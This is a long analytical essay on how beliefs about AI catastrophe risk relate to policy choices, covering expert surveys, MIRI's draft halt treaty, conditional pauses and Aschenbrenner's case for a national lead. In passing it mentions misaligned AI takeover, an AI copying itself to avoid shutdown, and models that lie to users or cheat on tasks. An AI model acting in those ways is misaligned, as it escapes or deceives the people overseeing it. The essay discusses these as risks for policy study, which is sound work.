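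AI researchers are probably less keen on regulation than the public, at least in one unusual case. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports their support for different policies on AI that has subjective experience, on a scale from −2 to +2:

| Policy | AI researchers' average |
|---|---|
| Governments do nothing, now or later | −1.17 |
| Governments ban such systems | −0.91 |
| Governments pass regulation now | −0.09 |
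| Developers put safeguards in place now | 0.79 |

The public's average for regulation now was 0.81. The researchers rejected both a ban and doing nothing, and on average wanted the developers themselves to take precautions. These figures can't be assumed to apply to superintelligence, since respondents might have had the AI's welfare in mind. But they show that a specialist who wants precautions may not want a government to impose them.

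### Which catastrophe people fear

People's answers to a question about speed don't show what kind of disaster they have in mind. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

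The attendees also rated where people working on these risks should put more or less effort, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on it. Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14.

This matters for governance because a policy can reduce one of these dangers while increasing the other. Suppose two attendees both put the total risk at 25 percent. The first assigns 20 points to misaligned takeover and 5 to a human seizure of power, and the second does the reverse. They also agree that a national project would increase the risk of misaligned takeover by a fifth, because it would be rushed, and cut the risk of human takeover by 30 percent, because a hostile state would be less likely to win. The project would then raise the first attendee's total to 27.5 percent and lower the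 second's to 20 percent.

If $m$ is the probability of misaligned takeover and $h$ that of human takeover, the project makes things worse whenever

$$0.2\,m > 0.3\,h$$

This depends only on the ratio of the two risks. The first attendee could halve both numbers, or double them, and would still have reason to oppose the project. With these assumptions, the overall level of risk has no bearing on the choice at all. (In reality it would matter for how much cost or delay a person would accept.)

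It also matters who might seize power. Human takeover includes domination by a rival, but also a coup by one's own government or by the head of a domestic AI company. If the second attendee mainly fears a coup, a national project might raise the risk of human takeover by 30 percent, bringing the total to 32 percent. The Summit survey put all these kinds of takeover in a single category, so the 43 people who wanted more effort on it could disagree completely about whether to build superintelligence in a government facility.

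The −0.14 measures how attendees would change the present allocation, not how likely they think misaligned takeover is. Someone could consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think it already gets a large enough share of the money. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Those with earlier dates also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between year and risk was only −0.25, and with 59 people the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01.

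The fields that most attendees thought deserved significantly more resources included advocacy, policy and governance, and US–China relations. Technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen. Attendees therefore favored political work, but the responses don't show which policies they wanted it to promote. One respondent wanted "slowdown/pause/moratorium" as a separate category and would have given it the highest rating.

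Some readers of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one school of thought, sent them memos about human takeover, and then polled them. One organiser replied that attendees' own votes had pushed many of those memos to the top, and that many people probably answered the poll before reading any. Another critic said a balanced meeting would need the strongest dissenters in each of several groups, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of those groups were decently represented.

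The objection seems right about the averages. Neither the 25 percent nor the +0.78 can represent AI safety researchers in general, let alone AI experts. It is weaker against the spread of answers. If people chosen for similar views still give probabilities from 5 to 95 percent, a more varied group is unlikely to agree more.

### What concerned and sceptical forecasters disagreed about

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought opponents together to find out why such gaps exist. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid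 for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

These figures aren't comparable with the Summit's, because "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy or population tiny for a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would therefore not count.

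The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

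So what were they disagreeing about? It wasn't whether powerful AI is coming, since both groups gave it about a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main differences:

- How long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant area.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI.
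- How well society will respond to the danger.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40 and 30 percent respectively, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. A sceptic with these views might see no urgent need for a halt now but still want international institutions that last for centuries.

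The fourth difference is itself a belief about governance. Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A correlation between risk estimates and policy views could therefore arise because what people expect governments to do affects how worried they are.

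The project did not study policy preferences, and its summary does not rank policies. One sceptic did volunteer that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both "easily cross the threshold" of being far too high. But this is one person's remark, and the sceptics' median was much lower, at 0.12 percent. If that whole risk were extinction, the expected toll would still be nearly 10 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Whether that justifies a halt depends on what would be lost by halting and whether the halt would work.

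### Whether foreign policy experts expect a treaty

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed people who know more about diplomacy than about AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from between 30 April and 16 June 2026, though only 237 people addressed every section. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. About 84 percent were based in North America, so the survey provides almost no evidence of what specialists in China think, and China's government would have to sign any serious treaty.

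More than 80 percent of the experts CFR surveyed expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. A plurality thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to binding rules for many countries. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70 percent called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. That goes beyond the survey question, which asked how far each of several events would shift respondents' forecasts if it happened in the next three years. More than 70 percent also said a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition.

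In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents also rated the likelihood that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, will be in force by 2035. This is close to, but not the same as, $q$, the chance that a treaty holds. One expert may answer "very unlikely" because she thinks governments won't try, and another because he thinks they would try but others would cheat. The first view is a reason to campaign for a treaty, and the second is a reason to prepare for a race. The questionnaire has no questions about the odds of catastrophe or which policy respondents would choose.

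CFR's respondents also split over how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Some 46 percent expected only two or three and 54 percent expected dozens, with few answers in between. The number of developers could affect views on a treaty as much as any estimate of danger. Inspecting two or three developers is manageable, but a halt that must bind dozens of states and companies needs far more intrusive verification. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected only two or three actors, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over, so CFR's overall figure depends heavily on the age of its members. Forty-three percent of respondents thought that a treaty would itself concentrate AI in fewer hands, a serious drawback for anyone who mainly fears a human takeover.

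### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would put all of these questions to the same specialists.

| What to ask | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| The chance of misaligned takeover if their government races, if it seeks a halt that holds, and if it seeks one that fails | Fear of AI from the belief that policy can reduce the danger |
| The chance of domination in the same three cases, by a rival and by their own side | Support for a national project from fear of one |
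| The chance that a halt would hold if the main powers sought it | "Governments won't try" from "it wouldn't work" |
| How bad each outcome would be, and how bad a ten-year delay | Values from forecasts |
| A ranking of the six policies in dispute | Wanting more governance from wanting a particular kind |

The conditional questions would need careful wording. States would probably agree to a halt only after a frightening accident, so respondents might estimate a high risk given a halt even if they think the halt itself would help. Researchers should ask what would happen if governments adopted the policy tomorrow and everything else stayed as it is now.

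The simplest test would use each person's difference in risk between the two courses:

$$D = P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{race}) - P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{seek a halt})$$

The two advisers who both said 20 percent would have $D$ values of +30 and −20 percentage points. If p(doom) predicted the rankings about as well as $D$ did, that would count against the claim that risk estimates leave policy open. If $D$ predicted them much better, that would be consistent with the claim, and researchers could then test which belief affects the predicted choices most. They could replace every respondent's $q$ with the group's average, leave the other answers alone, and count how many predicted choices change. They could then do the same with the risk of domination and each of the other beliefs. If neither p(doom) nor $D$ predicted much, differences in the rankings would more likely come from values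 or general attitudes to international cooperation.

About 320 respondents, fewer than CFR recruited, would be enough to measure a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1. The respondents would have to come from opposing camps and from China as well as the West, since a group chosen for its concern about AI would hide much of the variation. Asking some of them again a few weeks later would show how noisy the answers are.

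Even then, some people might choose a policy first and then give probabilities that support it. Researchers could test for this by showing a random half of the respondents a credible new assessment of how well inspectors could detect secret training runs. If the assessment raised those people's estimates of $q$ and moved their rankings towards a halt, doubts about verification were a real reason for opposing one. If only their estimates changed, their rankings had some other explanation.

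## Those who expect catastrophe and want an international halt

Surveys haven't asked the same specialists about the danger, the prospects of a treaty and the policy they want, but some writers have published their views on all three. The reasons they give may not be what caused their views, but anyone who argues from a risk to a policy has to state some of the beliefs that connect the two, and a reader can check how much the conclusion depends on each.

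The best-known case for an international halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, includes a draft treaty. A version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

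### From a risk of extinction to a treaty

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues don't ask readers to go that far. They argue from a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. Their case also depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Laid out step by step, it looks roughly like this:

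| Step in the argument | Is it about the size of the risk? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence built with present methods has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction | Yes |
| A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, despite the benefits of AI | No, it is a value judgement |
| Researchers can't solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence, unless states stop development | Partly, but it adds that delay would lower the risk |
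| Whoever builds it loses control of it, so nobody wins the race | Partly, but it adds that the builder's identity hardly matters |
| States can monitor the computing power needed to build it | No |
| The great powers share an interest in survival and will act on it | No |
| States can't safely wait for clearer signs of danger | No |

Scher and colleagues support their value judgement by pointing out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly than an AI catastrophe. Bostrom would accept a 10 percent risk in many of his scenarios, because he also counts the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the downsides of a halt, but they don't try to quantify them.

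The claim that nobody wins the race is hard to reconcile with a risk of only 10 percent. In the earlier treaty example, who wins can add at most $(1-m)\,d$ to the expected loss from racing, where $m$ is the chance of a misaligned takeover and $d$ is the badness of rival domination. With $d = 0.5$, this maximum is 0.025 for someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 95 percent and 0.45 for someone who puts it at 10 percent. So the reader who accepts only the 10 percent figure has up to 18 times as much reason to care who wins.

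Scher and colleagues do offer that reader a separate argument for a halt, based on fear of the people who would control AI. They expect that if a superintelligence's makers could control it, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of the most powerful technology ever built, with little public oversight. This argument won't persuade someone who would trust those people if they were American but not if they were Chinese, a position discussed in the next section.

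On alignment, they point to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Some hope that AI could do the alignment research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. But they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and that researchers would need to trust or control the systems before getting useful work from them. They therefore want to stop before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research. Bostrom would usually pause just after that point.

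Whether great powers would cooperate depends on what their leaders come to believe. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die from superintelligence would keep a treaty in good faith and help enforce it. They leave open whether leaders will come to expect this. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree. In the game-theoretic models covered earlier, each government must also know that the other is worried.

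Pessimism about AI doesn't by itself lead anyone to a treaty. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, called "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. Someone in that frame of mind has no reason to draft a treaty until they think governments might sign one. (MIRI's later turn from research to policy belongs to the section on changes of position.)

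### What the draft would prohibit

The draft sets up a coalition led by the United States and China, the only initial members of its Executive Council. The draft limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
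| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

Developers had passed the upper limit well before the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, and officials could exempt things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

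The limits also require states to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspection. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations a second, so reaching the banned scale on a cluster just small enough to escape the rule would take

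$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6\times10^{16}} \approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

This protection wears off if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's $10^{24}$ FLOP model in about nine days. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor them even if states could.

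The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as the only way to stop progress that chip limits would not prevent.

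### How states would check

Most of the checking depends on the fact that few companies can make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they require. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, where they could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which allow a data centre to run existing models but make it hard to train new ones. Taiwan might not be able to sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

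Existing chips are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues expect that a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100, although the draft's threshold is 16. Secret research would be even harder to find if it needed only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft provides for interviews with AI researchers, monitoring of their employment, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes these measures seem more manageable.

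The rules for surprise inspections seem to have a serious gap. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States and China both sit on that council, so as written either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites, spies and defectors, and checks between these two countries matter most. The draft lets both countries run independent verification efforts and forbids members to interfere with them, so a veto wouldn't necessarily make verification fail. But anyone who doubts that intelligence agencies could find a hidden project has a good reason to assign a low $q$, the probability that the treaty holds.

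### States outside the agreement

A state that refused to join could normally buy neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them. It could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, unless the coalition decided to end that too. If it tried to build superintelligence, members would usually start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. The draft authorizes "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and could not use the attack to change a regime or take territory.

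Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. They add that these precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they would work. Members of the agreement would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a state outside it would not have made that promise.

A country that left would still face these threats. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The threat of force is also much more credible against a small state than against either of the draft treaty's two founders, which have nuclear weapons. To address that problem, Scher and colleagues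 mention stronger options that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each founder permanently disable the other's chips.

One could believe everything the book says about AI and still doubt that the treaty it proposes would work. In an online discussion of the book, one reader argued that no treaty could do what the book proposes. The reader thought a threat this large would require something like a world government, which they considered nearly impossible, and had no realistic alternative to offer when pressed for one.

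### Four scenarios from one view of the danger

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote about the wider choice six months before the draft appeared. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, all from the assumption that misaligned superintelligence would probably cause extinction. In the "threat of sabotage" scenario, great powers keep AI development slow by threatening to damage one another's projects. "Light regulation" is close to the situation in 2025, with private companies in the lead. These are their ratings:

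| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No scenario is rated better than the halt in any column, so someone who accepts these ratings should prefer the halt whether they mainly fear AI, terrorists, war or dictators. In the earlier example of the two summit attendees, by contrast, the choice of policy depended on which catastrophe each person feared.

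But the ratings are only for a halt that succeeds. In terms of the treaty example, the table compares racing with a treaty that holds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among a halt's drawbacks, separately from the risks, but their table has no row for a halt that states attempt and fail to keep. A person could agree with every rating and still favour a national project if they thought that trying for a halt would mostly lead to cheating.

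Barnett and Scher seem well aware of this. In an appendix, they list the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute, and they say the most important is that a long halt is politically possible and technically enforceable. The list also includes the difficulty of alignment, the limits of defensive technology, and the expectation that China would notice and respond to an American project. They say their predictions and plans would change if these assumptions turned out to be substantially wrong. So they treat their beliefs about governance, as well as their beliefs about the danger, as open to dispute.

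Because they saw too little political will for a halt, they also made a more modest immediate request, asking governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if leaders ever decide to. Someone with a much lower risk estimate could support that. The sabotage scenario could even develop into an off switch, because sabotage works only if rivals can see into one another's projects. It also requires security that keeps terrorists from stealing the technology but still lets a rival state interfere, which is difficult to arrange.

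### High risk without an immediate halt

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and roughly on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades. The pause would cover larger models, the most useful hardware and better algorithms, nearly the same list as in MIRI's draft. Yet he wasn't sure that campaigning for a pause was a good idea.

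He worried about a partial pause. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to the others. If a ban covered large training runs but not algorithms or chips, progress could jump once the ban ended. Weak rules might drive careful people out of the field and leave it to reckless ones. He tentatively judged that an American law against training beyond the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and enforcement was patchy. His risk estimate is the same in both cases, and only his expectations about the policy differ.

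For the time being he favoured responsible scaling policies, which are commitments by AI companies to stop if their systems reach dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards are ready. People who think the risk is small or distant could accept these too, and he hoped they would establish the principle that some conditions justify a pause. He said that voluntary commitments would not be enough without regulation. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't make his reasons any worse, but they show why readers can't determine what caused a person's view from the reasons that person gives.

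Some readers thought he underestimated the public. One argued that surveys showed wide support for a global pause, and that moral disgust at AI companies could shut the industry down without a treaty. Another replied that a pause covering hardware would practically dismantle companies like Nvidia and eliminate many jobs, which voters who like the idea of a pause might oppose.

A participant in another online debate that year made a fuller case for a conditional pause, in which regulators stop development when a system fails a safety test. A system might fail, for example, if it could do 80 percent of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80 percent reliability. Researchers would then have more capable systems to study when the pause began, and clearer evidence of danger might win support for a longer one. The participant feared that public campaigns for an immediate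 halt would push companies to favour safety work that looks good over work that is effective. The participant also thought the best outcome might be a complete ban on progress towards AGI, perhaps alongside a closely monitored government project, but did not think the world could realistically achieve this.

The same participant remarked that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change these opinions, which depended on whether pausing would do better than not pausing. The participant was reasoning informally about the same difference between conditional risks.

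Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. If a test detects the danger only after training, the dangerous system already exists, and governments must control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which they think would require far more intrusive monitoring. Waiting would also let chips spread to more places and give states time to build secret facilities. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether regulators could set the trigger early enough, and partly on how much political support they would gain by waiting.

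Another disagreement is about persuasion. The blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the book contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with governments and industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case plainly. Both camps say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is more persuasive.

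### Whether a pause would ever end

Another contribution to the 2023 debate warned against a pause with no end date. It put the chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed expiry, at 10 to 50 percent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close every reactor. An AI pause might last even longer, since no one knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions.

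The author mainly feared that a long pause would require states to watch more and more people, because training gets cheaper every year. The author expected this to end in a global police state. A computation of $10^{24}$ FLOP then cost only about \$1 million. On one estimate of the brain's computing power, that much computation might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a human. The ceiling in MIRI's draft is also $10^{24}$ FLOP.

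The advocate of a conditional pause answered that states could also ban research and hardware improvements, which would be much easier than policing the whole world. MIRI's draft includes such bans, but they don't fully answer the objection. Governments would have fewer computers to monitor but more researchers, and they would have to forbid publications that most democracies now treat as free speech.

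The draft also makes a halt difficult to end, because it has no expiry date and amendments need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree that their methods work. Even then, either founder could refuse, and a government that was behind in AI might find reasons to do so.

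Unlike Karnofsky, the person who gave this warning didn't think the evidence for an AI catastrophe was strong, and said a police state would be the lesser evil if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. A higher risk estimate could therefore change this person's conclusion.

### What later events have changed

The warning about an indefinite pause relied partly on the good behaviour of GPT-4, which seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. The author complained that arguments for catastrophe had little to do with how real AI systems behave. Scher and colleagues note that researchers have since documented models lying to users and cheating on tasks. This makes the complaint harder to defend, although lying about a coding task is far less serious than trying to take over the world.

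Trust in companies has declined more. The case for conditional pauses cited OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to align superintelligence, as a sign that the company cared about safety, but OpenAI later disbanded the team. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. This weakens the hope that voluntary commitments would hold under competition, but it doesn't weaken the case for conditional pauses enforced by governments, which Karnofsky had said would be necessary anyway.

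Progress in AI could also make MIRI's draft treaty outdated. The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If newer models can help design their successors, a ban on new training would leave them available for that work, and inspectors would have to check what they are doing. Scher and colleagues warned that this would become harder as AI improved, and might become impossible. Supporters of a halt can take this as a reason to hurry, but it can also strengthen existing doubts that a treaty would hold.

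## Those who expect high risk and want a national project or a decisive lead

Some people who fear AI favor plans that rely on national power because they doubt treaties. In the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the United States must reach superintelligence first, through a project secured by the government. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject such a project and expect states to hold one another back by threatening sabotage. A third argument, common in online discussions, is that domination by a rival is a bigger danger than AI, so a country that unilaterally stops developing AI makes the world less safe.

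### How much danger these writers see

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave his most detailed estimate of the risk in 2021, when he reviewed a draft report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. Aschenbrenner gave his own numbers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021).

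| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 25% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 40% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 20% |
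| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.5% |

He expected other AI systems and rival armies to keep a rogue system in check, and thought an AI that took over might have better values than people. Carlsmith replied that competing AI systems could restrain one another and still leave humans as powerless as chimpanzees are today.

In March 2023, Aschenbrenner gave a higher estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), putting the chance of extinction or something similarly bad within 20 years at about 5 percent. In the same post he called himself optimistic, partly because he expected society to wake up to AI as abruptly as it had to Covid, so his estimate already assumes a strong public response. In the 2024 essay he wrote that a failure to control superhuman AI "could easily be catastrophic".

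Hendrycks and colleagues describe a greater danger, but only under one policy. In an "intelligence recursion", AI systems would do all the research needed to build their successors. If people started one at full speed with the best safeguards available in 2025, they think losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Someone could agree and still give a p(doom) of 5 percent if they expected governments to prevent such a recursion.

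Aschenbrenner's 5 percent matches the median AI researcher's answer in the 2023 survey covered earlier and is a fifth of the median at the Summit on Existential Security, so it hardly singles him out as someone who would want a wartime project. He was worried about China before he gave that estimate. In the 2021 review, he wrote that if the danger from AI was mostly a remote possibility that nobody could do much about, decisions should focus on other risks, such as China getting AI first. His risk estimate then rose tenfold in under two years, though the two figures cover different periods and outcomes, and he remained worried about China. One person's history is weak evidence, but his policy preference seems to follow his fear of a rival more closely than his fear of AI.

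### How a lead could buy safety

The argument for a lead starts from the military value of superintelligence. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner recalls the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably let whoever held it destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

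He also thinks China could catch up. In the previous decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could probably make adequate chips at two or three times the American cost. The main American advantage would be better algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But spies could steal the algorithms or a finished system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, the American lead may be much shorter than public comparisons of models suggest.

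Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because countries would gain too much by cheating. Arms control in the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained either side little. He thinks an AI agreement would be more like complete nuclear disarmament, which would have been far less stable because the first country to cheat would have had the only bombs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect frightened leaders to keep a treaty in good faith, but Aschenbrenner argues that leaders who understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand the value of a few months' lead.

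His alternative is to get well ahead and then slow down. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself), or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still finish first. A country with a two-month lead would have to race straight through. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on their own AI. (Amodei's support for a lead by democracies comes in a later section.)

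Let $L$ be the lead, $D$ the delay that safety requires, and $M$ the margin a country must keep to have a decisive advantage. The plan works if

$$L - D \ge M$$

Nobody knows $D$. Suppose that the safety work takes $\tau$ months on average, and is equally likely to succeed in any month in which it hasn't yet succeeded. The chance that it succeeds before the whole lead is gone is then $1-e^{-L/\tau}$:

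| Average time the safety work takes | 2-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 86% |
| 10 years | 2% | 18% |

A lead matters most to people who think alignment is hard enough to need extra time but easy enough to solve in a year or two. Aschenbrenner says a two-year lead could be decisive, and it would be for someone who expects solving alignment to take about a year. Someone who expects it to take a decade will think that even a two-year lead will probably run out first. In his 2023 post on For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner argued that slow progress so far was almost no evidence against a solution, because only about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the problem is unsolved, but they expect it to take so long that a lead of any realistic length would be useless.

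The margin $M$ is a bigger problem. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that mere months might be enough if AI improved very fast. If $M$ is two years, a two-year lead leaves no time to spare. If $M$ is three months, the same lead leaves 21 months to spare, but a margin that short is enough only if AI is improving very fast, which is presumably when it is hardest to control.

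Even a leader with time to make its AI safer might decide not to use it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the model covered earlier, a leader who knows every team's capability sets its safety level at $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is its enmity towards the others. If $\Delta = 0.4$ and $e = 0.5$, the safety level is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if the lead and enmity both double. So if a government persuaded its citizens to fund a bigger lead by telling them that a Chinese victory would end freedom, the added enmity could cancel out the safety gained from the lead.

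### Putting the state in charge

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that private companies couldn't carry out this plan because they can't defend themselves against a determined foreign intelligence service, and because competition would stop them from slowing down together. He expects the government's relationship with the AI labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes cloud companies, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

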